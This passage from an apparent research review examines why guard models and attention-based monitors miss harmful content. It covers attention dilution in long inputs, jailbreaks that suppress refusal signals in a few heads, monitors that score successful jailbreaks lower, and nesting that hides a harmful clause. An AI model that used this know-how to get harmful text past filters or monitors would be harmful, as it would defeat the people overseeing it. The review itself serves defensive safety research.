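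When given 500 documents, BlockSearch named the correct one for 95.8% of questions, but with 10,000 documents it did so for only 0.2%. In one layer where the model forms its answer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only 36%, so information from other documents had largely replaced information from the correct one. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model without special training for the task, also fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

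The number of documents explains only part of the change in attention. In the heads that carried the retrieval signal, the correct document's weight fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, which reduced its odds by a factor of about 2,800. If the scores had stayed the same, making the collection 20 times larger would have reduced the odds by a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 came from a fall in the correct document's score relative to the others, which means that *m* in the formula shrank while *T* grew.

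The design of BlockSearch helps locate the source of that fall, because the model encodes each document separately and adding documents does not change the keys of those already there. The codes assigned to the documents varied with the size of the collection, but Gollapudi and colleagues found that this had almost no effect. The fall must therefore come mainly from changes in the query vector, which earlier layers compute while reading the whole collection. Dilution in those layers may have made the query worse at finding the correct document, but the measurements do not rule out other effects of a collection far larger than any in training.

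Some attention heads still picked out the correct document at input sizes where the model had begun to fail. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in the measured layer ranked the correct document first for 33% of questions, while the model named it for 18.8%. This comparison somewhat favours the heads, because it counts a success if any head is right, and the model has no label to identify that head. With 10,000 documents, at least one head in this layer ranked the correct document first for only 8% of questions.

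The first remedy was Nakanishi's length-aware softmax. The second was document-level sparse attention, which removes distractors instead of rescaling scores. At layer 16 of 28, the model ranks the documents by attention score and keeps the top 256, and later layers attend only to those. The comparison below includes a conventional search model of the same size, which represents each document as a single vector.

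| System | 500 documents | 5,000 documents | 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| With length-aware softmax | 95.5% | 33.8% | about 17% |
| With sparse attention | 96.0% | 38.2% | 18.8% |
| With both | 95.5% | 38.2% | about 20% |
| Conventional search model | 95.5% | 38.5% | 20.2% |

Both remedies closed most of the gap to the conventional model, which is evidence that dilution was a major cause of the collapse. A third remedy, which added a learned constant to the softmax denominator, reached only 2.5% with 10,000 documents. Such a constant cannot restore weight that the correct document has lost to thousands of others.

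With 10,000 documents, length-aware softmax raised the correct document's attention weight from 0.0018 to 0.019, still far below the 0.82 that BlockSearch had with 500. The correct document's score rose with the size of the collection, but the combined weight of the others rose faster. An answer can evidently depend on a document that receives less than 2% of the attention in these heads.

Keeping only 256 documents removes most of the competition for attention and gives the later layers as many documents as they handled in training, so either effect could explain the gain from sparse attention. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, sparse attention raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.5% to 78.5%, close to the conventional model's 79.5%. Adding length-aware softmax lowered accuracy by several points, so the two remedies do not always combine well.

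Gollapudi and colleagues trained only two small base models, and training for retrieval reduced the models' general abilities. A guard model's search is also less specific, because it has to recognise many kinds of harm, whereas BlockSearch can compare every document with a question. If the shortlist left out the harmful clause in our contract, the later layers could not process it, however sharply they focused on the rest.

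## What attention measurements show inside guard models

In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues measured attention dilution directly by reading the attention weights inside six guard models, then changed what the models could attend to. The models were Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard with its strict setting, and YuFeng-XGuard. Their mean unsafe recall fell from 78.6% at 256 words to 28.8% at 32,768 words.

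### Attention at the moment of the verdict

These models produce their verdict at the last token, which usually belongs to the template around the input. Chen and colleagues measured the attention weights from this token to all the others. In each layer, they averaged the weights over the heads and summed them separately for the harmful passage, the filler and the template. They then averaged each sum over the layers to get three shares that add up to 1.

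In a model with two layers of two heads each, the passage might get weights of 0.02 and 0.10 in the first layer and 0.30 and 0.06 in the second. The layer averages are then 0.06 and 0.18, and the passage's share is the average of those, 0.12. Because every head counts equally, the share doesn't show that one head gave the passage a weight of 0.30.

As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. The filler's share rose at every step, while the template's fell slightly in most models.

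In the control set, where a repeated harmful passage fills the whole input, the share of attention on harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256. This shows that length alone does not shift attention to the template. However, the control could hardly have shown dilution, because every copy counts as harmful text and the only other text is the template, which stays the same length.

### A smaller fall than the formula suggests

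With a fixed attention margin, how far the passage's share falls depends on the size of that margin. For a passage of 80 tokens, in a head that attends only to the passage and equally scored filler, the formula gives:

| Attention margin | Share at 256 tokens | Share at 32,768 tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.0024 | 128-fold |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.047 | 19-fold |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 3.7-fold |

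The measured fall resembles the one in the table's last row, but the shares were much lower. Even the 5% of heads that responded most to the passage gave it only 3% to 15% of their attention, on average, at 32,768 words. If a head like those in the table had ended at 3% to 15%, its share would have fallen 7- to 27-fold. In BlockSearch, by contrast, Gollapudi and colleagues found a steeper fall than fixed scores would produce.

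The guard models' margins may have widened as the inputs grew. But the averages mix very different heads, and attention falls less in any head that gives the template a lot of weight, because the filler has to outweigh the template as well as the passage. The published averages do not separate these explanations.

The longer inputs could also contain longer passages, which would receive more attention and so reduce the fall. Chen and colleagues built 30,400 inputs from about 15,200 passages, using each passage once with random filler and once with related filler, so inputs of different lengths contain different passages. A 256-word input can't hold a passage longer than 256 words, and the responses in one source dataset average 272. The paper's appendix gives the average passage length for each source but not for each input length. However, the passages would have to be many times longer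 to turn a 128-fold fall into a fivefold one.

### The margin between "unsafe" and "safe"

Chen and colleagues next measured the verdict's logit margin, which is positive when the model favours "unsafe". In all six models, the average margin on harmful inputs was lower for the longest inputs than for the shortest, and in several models the margin went from positive to negative on many inputs. In the repeated-passage control, most models' margins stayed level or rose slightly.

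The control's margins held steady, but its recall fell by an average of 18 points across all the models in the benchmark. A model with steady margins should keep its recall unless it stops producing readable verdicts. The loss in the control may therefore come mainly from the seven models whose attention Chen and colleagues did not measure. If so, the six measured models are not typical, and their attention cannot explain why length alone lowers recall in the others.

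A falling margin may mean either that the model is detecting the harmful passage less well or that it has become more likely to answer "safe" whatever the input contains. *When Long Contexts Break Logic* reports the second kind of problem in three general-purpose models that answered logic questions with the evidence placed inside a long text. Many apparent failures came from a biased decision rule, and simple corrections raised accuracy to between 0.83 and 0.93 on several types of question. The right correction depended on where the evidence was in the text.

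Some of the guard models' loss of recall on long inputs seems to come from flagging less of everything, harmful or harmless. At 32,768 words, Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard still almost always gave a readable verdict, but their mean recall had fallen from 82.2% to 32.7% and their mean false-positive rate from 16.6% to 8.5%. A lower threshold for long inputs would recover some of the missed harm but, judging by Qwen3Guard's two settings, not all of it. Chen and colleagues measured attention and margins only on harmful inputs, so they could not compare how far the margins of harmful and harmless inputs moved.

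### Do attention, margin and recall move together?

Attention, verdict margins and recall all fall with length, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations. They took the average attention on the passage, the average verdict margin and the recall for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths. They then removed the part of each quantity that a linear fit to the logarithm of length predicts, and correlated what remained.

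| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and verdict margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Verdict margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

If attention affected recall only through the verdict margin, and the relations were linear, the last partial correlation would be about 0.65 × 0.83 = 0.54, which is close to the observed 0.56. But a strong link between margin and recall was almost guaranteed, because a model flags an input when its margin is positive.

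The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for all three partial correlations, but these treat the 48 combinations of model and length as independent observations, when they are eight measurements on each of six models. If one model gives passages more attention than another at every length and also has higher recall at every length, that difference enters the calculation eight times. In the extreme case, where all the evidence came from differences between models, there would be only six independent observations, and a correlation of 0.56 or stronger would arise by chance about 25% of the time. Comparing each model only with itself at other lengths would be a better test. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a chain from attention to verdict, not as proof of cause.

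Averages also don't show whether a model missed the particular inputs in which the passage lost the most attention. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) made that comparison for each input, though on a retrieval task. Five general-purpose models with up to three billion parameters had to find a four-digit code in a text of up to 2,048 tokens. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the attention on the sentence with the code explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

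Most of that relationship came from texts that contained a second, conflicting code for the same item. Without such a conflict, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, and neutral filler had almost no effect on most of the models. LongGuard's inputs are closer to the texts without conflicts, since encyclopedia filler does not contradict a harmful passage, but recall still fell steeply. This is possibly because a question about a named code specifies exactly what to look for, while a guard model has to detect any of several kinds of harm.

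### A small group of selective heads

Attention heads differ greatly in how much attention they give the passage. Across the six guard models, the 5% of heads that attended to it most accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to the passage, and the top 10% accounted for 44% to 71%. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 5% is about 51 heads. No single head accounted for more than 3% of the attention to the passage.

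A large total can simply mean that the passage is long, so Chen and colleagues also defined a selectivity ratio:

σ = ( attention on passage ÷ tokens in passage ) / ( attention on filler ÷ tokens in filler ).

A head that gives 10% of its attention to an 80-token passage and 40% to 32,000 tokens of filler has a ratio of 100, because the average passage token gets 100 times as much weight as the average filler token. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of 1. If all passage tokens have one score and all filler tokens have another, the ratio σ equals e^*m*, so a ratio of 100 corresponds to an attention margin *m* of 4.6.

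Chen and colleagues ranked each model's heads by this ratio at all eight lengths and selected the 5% with the best average rank. These heads favoured the harmful passage at every length, and most lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers. General-purpose models have a similar group called retrieval heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of a token when the model copies it. According to *DySCO* (2026), retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads. The similarity in percentages means little, because Chen and colleagues chose the 5% cut-off themselves and selected heads for favouring the harmful passage, not for copying.

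To test whether safety training had created the selective heads, researchers gave the same inputs to the general-purpose models from which the six guards were built. At 256 words, the top 5% of heads accounted for a similar share of the attention to the passage in each guard and its original model, differing by at most 8 percentage points. At 32,768 words, the share was 8 to 20 points higher in the guards. The guards' top heads also gave the passage about 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the original models' top heads did.

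Chen and colleagues conclude that training strengthened existing heads instead of creating new ones. The rankings of all heads before and after training support this, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96. The evidence from the top heads is weaker, since the share that a guard had in common with its original model ranged from about 17% for YuFeng-XGuard to 63% for the two NemotronGuard models. In some models, training evidently changed which heads attend most to harmful text. The original models do not produce safety verdicts, so the comparison cannot show whether the increased attention to harmful text improves detection.

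### Hiding the filler

Correlations cannot show whether more attention to the passage would change the verdict, so Chen and colleagues intervened. They used harmful inputs of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 words. In the first experiment, they controlled which text the model could attend to but kept the template visible throughout.

| Visible text | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful passage and all the filler | 47.8% |
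| Harmful passage only | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random filler, without the passage | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler raised recall by more than 22 points. In the third condition, where the visible text was short and harmless, the models flagged fewer inputs, which rules out the possibility that they flag any short text more readily. Because no harmful text was visible, the 24.0% flagged in this condition are false alarms rather than recall in the usual sense. That rate is higher than the 16% to 17% of ordinary harmless inputs that the six models flagged at the two greatest lengths.

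The experiment measures the total effect of the filler, and dilution may be only part of it. Hiding the filler stops it from taking attention from the passage in any layer, but also removes any direct influence it has on the verdict. For example, sixty pages of harmless text might lead a guard model to treat the whole input as safe even if its attention to the harmful clause were unchanged.

Recall also stayed below the 78.6% that the same models reached on 256-word inputs. Masking text from attention normally leaves the remaining tokens at their original positions, with a long gap between the passage and the verdict. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* found that accuracy dropped even when models could attend only to the relevant tokens. Liu suspects that the gap causes the drop. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, hiding a 32,000-token filler cut retrieval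 accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. If masking disturbed the guard models in a similar way, the 70.2% recall understates how well they would judge the passage in a short text.

The 47.8% baseline does not fit the main results, in which the six models' mean recall was 39.8% at 16,384 words and 28.8% at 32,768. An average of 47.8% over the three lengths would require about 75% at 8,192 words, but recall had fallen to 52.8% by 4,096. The paper does not explain the difference. The experiment may have taken verdicts directly from the scores for "unsafe" and "safe", which would avoid counting unreadable answers as misses.

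### Amplifying attention to the passage

The second experiment left all the text visible and changed only the selective heads. In each of them, Chen and colleagues multiplied the last token's attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. If a head gives the passage a share *a*, multiplying by α changes the share to

α*a* / ( 1 + (α − 1)*a* ).

A share of 0.05 becomes 0.30 when the multiplier α is 8. Recall rose by 1.5 points with a multiplier of 2, 3.8 with 4 and 6.4 with 8, and it rose in all six models. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

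This is the best evidence in the study that attention to the passage affects the verdict, because the filler and its position stay the same. The comparison with random heads is less informative. Most heads give the passage so little attention that multiplying it by eight adds little, as when a share of 0.003 becomes 0.024. A fairer control would add the same amount of attention in both groups. Chen and colleagues ran both experiments only on harmful inputs, so it would also be useful to amplify attention to harmless passages, since the method might raise false alarms too.

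The gain was small even though the intervention was strong. At 32,768 words, the top heads gave the passage 3% to 15% of their attention on average, and a multiplier of 8 would raise those shares to roughly 21% to 58%. That multiplier also exceeds the 3.0- to 5.1-fold drop in average attention that accompanied the loss of recall. But recall was still rising at the largest multiplier, so stronger amplification might have added more.

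### How much of the loss this accounts for

Compared with the 78.6% recall on 256-word inputs, the models in these experiments had lost about 31 points. Amplification recovered 6.4 points, or about a fifth of the loss, and hiding the filler recovered about 73% of it. With the lower baseline from the main results, the loss would be at least 38 points, and the same gains would be about a sixth and under 60% of it. These fractions are rough because the short and long inputs contained different passages.

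The fifth measures only one route, from the passage to the last token through the selective heads. At the greatest length, other heads account for about half to two thirds of the attention to the passage, and the experiment did not change them. It also left earlier tokens unchanged, although these may collect information about the passage and relay it to the last token. Much of the gap between the two interventions could come from dilution along those routes or from harmless filler pushing the verdict towards "safe". Restoring attention to the passage in every head and at every token, with the filler still visible, would help tell these explanations apart.

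## Whether attention weights explain missed harm

Low attention on a harmful passage does not by itself explain why a model missed it. Other text may have influenced the verdict more, or a few important heads may have attended little to the passage while most still attended to it. Researchers were debating what attention weights can explain years before anyone measured them in guard models. More recent jailbreak studies measure attention in the protected model, the LLM that a filter guards, and propose explanations that compete with dilution.

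### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then use one attention layer to combine the results into a verdict. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a verdict, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, such as how much deleting each one changes the verdict, and a very different set of weights should produce a different verdict.

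The models often failed both tests. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of deleting it averaged about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Randomly shuffling the weights often hardly changed the verdict. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the verdict almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but it gave the same score when they moved the attention to "was".

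The clearest exception was a set of hospital discharge summaries, averaging 1,858 tokens, that the model had to check for diabetes. When it classed a patient as diabetic, changing the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate the diagnosis, so the model needs to attend to them. A long contract with one harmful clause is more like these summaries than like a film review, where many words express the same opinion.

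Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model, so weights that no trained model would produce are weak evidence against attention as an explanation. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. An average film review has 179 weights and the verdict is a single number, so many combinations of weights can give the same verdict.

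They supported this with experiments on the same kind of network. Giving every word equal weight barely lowered performance on one set of news articles, so attention could not explain much on that task. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706. They then used the trained weights to guide a simpler network that reads each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so the trained weights picked out useful words.

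Finally, they trained whole models to give the same verdicts with different attention. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the simpler network usually did poorly when guided by them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether an explanation must be plausible (make sense to a person) or faithful (describe how the model reached its verdict). They accept that the alternative weights should make researchers cautious about claiming that attention is a faithful explanation.

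Later work pointed out that raw weights leave out the size of a token's value vector, which also affects how much the token contributes. A token with a weight of 0.02 and a vector of length 20 contributes more than one with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 1. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists corrections for vector size among the improvements that followed the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the argument that whether attention explains a verdict depends heavily on the task.

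Experiments can address these objections in several ways. Editing the weights in a running model tests whether they affect its verdict. When Chen and colleagues amplified attention to harmful passages, recall rose by up to 6.4 points. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the guard models would not have produced the amplified weights themselves. Replacing some of the text lets the model compute its own weights but also changes the information it receives. Training a model with a different attention rule, such as length-aware softmax, lets all its parts adjust to each other, but the experiment then compares two different models. Agreement between these methods would be much better evidence than a result from any one of them.

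### Falling attention in the protected model

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured what happens to attention when a jailbreak succeeds. For every head, they added up the weights from the last input token to the words of the harmful request. They did this once for the request alone and once with the jailbreak text around it, and took the ratio:

attention rate = attention on the request with surrounding text ÷ attention on the request alone.

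A head that gives the request 0.40 of its attention when it stands alone and 0.12 inside a jailbreak has a rate of 0.3.

The tests used 100 harmful requests and four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The attention rate fell between the start and the end of the attack in all four models. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. With other types of jailbreak, attention to the request also fell as more attacks succeeded. Two existing defences that alter the text of the prompt raised the attention rate and reduced the number of successful attacks.

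The main attack had as much added text at the end as at the start, so extra tokens cannot explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. In the softmax formula, *T* stayed constant and the request's margin *m* over the other text shrank. In LongGuard, by contrast, *T* grew while the filler stayed neutral.

The median also counts every head equally, including those that already gave the request almost no attention, so it does not show whether the heads that matter for refusal attended less to the request. The link between attention and success does not show that one caused the other, because each change to the surrounding text could have affected both.

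A successful jailbreak can also remove only so much attention from a harmful request. The model does not refuse, but it must still take in enough of the request to answer it. A guard model's verdict of "safe" does not show that the guard took in the harmful passage, since it would give the same verdict if it had missed the passage entirely.

### Suppressed heads and surviving signals

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for information about harm that remains inside a model after a jailbreak succeeds. They measured how strongly each attention head pushed the model in the refusal direction at the end of the user's instructions. The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests.

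They compared harmful requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answered. About 10,000 attack samples yielded only 176 such pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3, they examined 416 attention heads in the first 13 layers. The jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal in 21 heads, most of them in the earliest layers, and strengthened it in 17, mainly in the middle layers. Another 80 heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests and changed little under attack. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern.

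When Yin and colleagues artificially suppressed the refusal signal in the weakened heads, Llama 3 answered 99.5% of harmful requests that it normally refused, and Llama 2 answered 83.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads produced rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing the signal in a few heads can therefore be enough to prevent refusal, although Yin and colleagues don't claim that real jailbreaks work only this way.

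The researchers also built a detector that reads the refusal signal from a broad set of heads. With Llama 3 8B, its F1 score averaged 0.888 over ten test sets, compared with 0.797 when they treated the model's own refusals as verdicts. With Qwen 7B, the scores were 0.860 and 0.506. These models therefore contained usable information about harm that their replies did not reflect. But the Llama 3 detector also wrongly flagged 58% of harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous, though the model itself refused 67% of them.

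The surviving signal was weaker than the signal from an ordinary harmful request. Under successful attacks, its average size in the middle layers was 44% lower in Llama 2 and 28% lower in Llama 3 8B. So besides suppressing particular heads, the attacks could also have caused some general loss of information about the request, as dilution would.

To find out which words caused the changes, Yin and colleagues multiplied each token's attention weight by the refusal signal in its value vector, rather than treating the weight alone as the token's contribution. The words of the original request contributed similarly little to the weakened and strengthened heads, with medians within ±0.15 on a standardised scale. The text added around the request contributed about −1.5 to the weakened heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones, so it accounted for most of the difference between the two groups. The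 request could still have lost attention, because the attention weight is only one of the two numbers multiplied to calculate its contribution.

In these results, the strengthened heads react to the jailbreak text itself, so part of their signal may reflect the style of an attack instead of the harm in the request. Testing the heads on harmless requests wrapped in the same text would separate the two.

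A smaller test on Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern, with 62 weakened heads in early layers and 83 strengthened heads in later ones. Only 40 successful attacks were available, so the result is preliminary evidence that the pattern extends to larger models.

### Local changes in attention

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared three instruction-tuned models' attention weights on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts. They averaged the weights over all heads and prompts in each layer and plotted the differences as heat maps. The differences were concentrated in particular places, which they describe as "targeted rerouting of attention rather than global disruption".

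The maps are weak evidence for rerouting. Kadali and Papalexakis interpreted them by eye, and averaging over heads could hide a large change in a few heads. The jailbreaks and harmless prompts were also different texts, so their wording or length could have caused local differences in attention. The classifiers also distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts in Mamba 2, which does not use attention. Jailbreaks can therefore be recognisable from a model's internal state without any change in attention weights.

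The researchers also tried to block jailbreaks by skipping parts of a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. Skipping the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak blocked 78 of 100 attacks, and the model still replied normally to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention in the selected places blocked 61 attacks, with normal replies to 92 harmless prompts. Some of the important computation may therefore happen outside attention. However, skipping a whole layer also disrupts the model more, and the researchers counted incoherent replies as blocked attacks.

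### Different predictions

Dilution, suppression and rerouting can all end in the same wrong verdict, but in their simplest forms they predict different changes inside a model:

| Account | Attention on the harmful passage | Effect of substituting neutral text of the same length | Signs of harm in other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Falls across many heads as text grows | Little recovery | Weaken as text grows |
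| Suppression | Need not fall | Suppressed heads recover | Remain |
| Rerouting | Falls in heads drawn to particular words | Affected heads recover | Remain where attention is unchanged |

If a few words attract attention, the harmful passage receives a smaller share, as it would under dilution. A tester therefore cannot distinguish rerouting from dilution by that drop alone, and would also have to measure where the attention went and what the text there contributed to the verdict.

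LongGuard's main result fits dilution best, since recall fell as more neutral encyclopedia text was added. Hu and colleagues' main attack kept the length constant, which points instead to stronger competition from particular words. If suppression is the cause, restoring attention to the request might help little, because the surrounding text would still push the important heads away from refusal. Different misses may therefore have different causes. Testing Yin and colleagues' detector on long inputs that a guard model has missed would show whether harmless filler also leaves a usable signal.

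### A harm score that ranks attacks backwards

If information about harm remains inside the protected model, a provider could use it to screen prompts before the model replies. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a score based on this information catches the attacks that would succeed. They presented each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests both plainly and inside a jailbreak wrapper. Because the harmless requests had wrappers too, a score that only detected wrappers could not separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

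The researchers computed a harm score from attention in Llama 3.1 8B. They then ran the model on the original prompts and used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether the replies were harmful.

| | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that received a harmful reply | 5% | 27% |
| AUC, harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUC, answered against refused harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

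Wrapping made the requests more dangerous and the harmful ones harder to recognise. Much of the harm signal remained, with an AUC of 0.803 even when harmless requests had the same kinds of wrapper. But successful attacks, which matter most, usually scored lower than failed ones (AUC 0.220).

Most of the attacks that a filter based on this score would block pose little danger. At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, it blocked 31 of the 73 wrapped attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded without the filter. The filter was still useful, because it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would at the same false-positive rate.

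One possible reason is that the score and the model's refusal depend on overlapping signals. A request that registers only weakly as harmful would then receive a low score and be more likely to get an answer. The same reversal appears among plain requests, which fits this explanation, though only five of those requests received harmful replies. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrapping may weaken the features behind the score and separately change the processes that control compliance. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiment does not identify the cause.

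The attention measurements did contain information about whether an attack worked. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the measurements to predict which attacks had worked, its AUC on wrapped harmful requests was 0.930. The original score was trained to recognise harmful requests from the same measurements.

Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, did not show the same reversal. Its assessment of the prompts predicted jailbreak success with an AUC of 0.507, close to chance. On 350 jailbreaks from another collection, its AUC was 0.625, while the attention score's was 0.359. A separate guard may therefore add more protection than a monitor that tends to fail on the same prompts as the model it checks. However, the comparison is not fully independent, because Llama Guard also judged the replies.

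The main test has only 27 successful attacks, and the choice of judge affects which ones count. With Qwen3 as a second judge, only 14 counted, but the AUC for success stayed at 0.220. The result varied more between protected models than between judges, so the reversal is not a general property of attention scores. With each model's own attention, the AUC was 0.078 for Qwen, which had only ten successes, and 0.470 for Mistral, which already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests.

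### Where to read attention

An attention score can also change because of where a monitor measures it. Suppose a monitor measures attention to the first 20 words of a user's message. In a plain prompt those words are the request, but in a jailbreak they may be the start of the text wrapped around it. The score could change because the model reacts differently to the request or because the monitor is measuring attention to different words.

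Luo and colleagues avoided this by inserting a short probe of three learned vectors into the system instructions. They measured how much the last token attended to the probe. The user's text comes after the probe, so it cannot change the probe's keys. The probe's attention weight can change only if the last token's query changes or if other tokens draw more or less attention.

Competition remains a problem, because a fixed position does not guarantee a fixed share of attention. Wrapping lowered the total attention on the system instructions from 0.383 to 0.225. Luo and colleagues therefore divided the probe's attention by the attention on the whole system region, which always contains 13 tokens. Within one head, if *P* is the set of probe tokens and *R* is the set of tokens in the system region, the softmax denominator cancels:

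(sum of *a*ⱼ over *P*) / (sum of *a*ⱼ over *R*) = (sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over *P*) / (sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over *R*).

The right-hand side does not include the user's tokens, so adding more of them cannot directly dilute this ratio. With a simple average over the selected heads, the correction raised the AUC for predicting successful attacks only from 0.099 to 0.154. A classifier retrained on the corrected measurements reached 0.351, closer to chance (0.5) but still reversed. Prompt length explained only about 4% of the variation in the original score.

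The reversal does not depend on the learned probe. Luo and colleagues tried four other measures, including one that inserted no extra tokens and one based on the model's tendency to refuse, and all gave similar results, with AUCs for success from 0.145 to 0.248.

The correction removes competition only at the final step. A wrapper could still dilute attention in earlier layers and so change the last token's query, as appeared to happen in BlockSearch when the collection of documents grew. The experiment also used jailbreak wrappers rather than tens of thousands of words of neutral filler. The results are good evidence that dilution at the last token does not determine which jailbreaks succeed, but the experiment does not test why guard models miss one harmful clause in a sixty-page contract.

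## What nesting adds to length

Encyclopedia filler and jailbreak text surround a harmful passage, but real inputs often also place it inside containers. In the supplier contract, for example, a harmful sentence might appear in a quoted email inside a list inside an annex. The sentence's nesting depth is the number of containers that enclose it, here three. Nested inputs tend to be longer than flat ones, so a filter may miss more harm in them only because of their length.

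### Three effects of a container

Each container adds wrapper tokens, such as headings, bullets, brackets and quotation marks. It can also move related parts further apart, as when a heading on page 40 applies to an item on page 43, and it can add a step to working out what an item means. For example, a request to forward confidential files to an outside address is an attack under the heading "Tasks for the assistant" but a warning under "Fraudulent messages to report". If the "Tasks for the assistant" heading is itself inside a chapter of training examples, the request is harmless there too.

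The wrapper tokens usually take little attention. If each level adds ten tokens, eight levels add 80. For a single target token with an attention margin of 5, these lower its attention weight from 0.37 to 0.31 in a 256-token input, but only from 0.00451 to 0.00450 in one of 32,768 tokens. Some formats add far more. In JSON, a common data format, a quotation mark inside a quoted string needs a backslash before it. If that string is then placed inside another string, the quotation mark and its backslash each need another backslash. A quotation mark *n* levels down therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 backslashes, or 255 at eight levels.

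Distance can affect a model even without extra tokens. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) renumbered the token positions in prompts to 33 public language models so that the final question appeared to come later. A gap of 64 positions changed accuracy by up to 0.44. Sixteen of the models use rotary position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. The change was statistically significant in 63 of 64 combinations of rotary model and gap. Shifting all positions equally, which preserves every distance, changed only 40 of 948,000 answers from the rotary models and five others. But a gap in the numbering is much more unusual than three pages of ordinary text, so the experiment does not show how much distance matters in a contract.

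### A deep phrase in a flat sequence

A transformer receives the annex, the list and the email as one sequence of tokens, including their brackets and bullets. It can compare the last token's query with the key of a word nested eight levels deep as directly as with the key of a word that isn't nested. The softmax formula has no term for depth, so depth alone need not dilute attention.

Nesting can still lower a passage's share of attention by changing the attention scores. Attention heads that respond to a real threat may also respond to a heading such as "Threats to report". In later layers, the containers can also change the passage's keys. A lower score may be correct if the heading shows that the passage is only an example.

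### If information moved up level by level

Attention would fall much faster if information had to pass through every container. Suppose a token at the end of the email collects information from the harmful sentence, a token at the end of the list collects it from the email, and so on up to the verdict. If each of four levels passes on a share of 0.3, the verdict receives

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081.

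At eight levels, the share would be about 0.00007. Going from one level to four would reduce the odds by a factor of about 52. With a constant attention margin, an input would need 52 times as many distractors to reduce the odds by the same factor.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed a way to estimate such indirect contributions from measured attention weights. Their method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each path from an input token through the layers and adds up the results for all paths. If *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₗ are the matrices of weights in the successive layers, rollout is the matrix product

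*A*ₗ × … × *A*₂ × *A*₁.

The simple product of 0.3s leaves out residual connections. In each layer, a transformer adds the output of attention to the vector that the token already had, so a token keeps its own information while it collects more. Abnar and Zuidema approximate this by averaging the attention matrix *W* with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for a token keeping what it has:

*A* = 0.5 *W* + 0.5 *I*.

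In a model with four layers, if we ignore any attention that a token pays to itself, a step with an attention weight of 0.3 now counts as 0.15, and staying in place for one layer counts as 0.5. The path through all four levels has to take a step in every layer, so it contributes 0.15⁴, or about 0.0005. The sentence's information can also go straight to the last token in one layer and stay in place for the other three. If the last token gives the sentence a weight of 0.3 in every layer, each of these direct paths contributes 0.15 × 0.5³, or about 0.019. The direct step can happen in any of the four layers, so the four direct paths together contribute 0.075, about 150 times as much as the path through the containers. A direct weight of only 0.002 in each layer would match the path through the containers.

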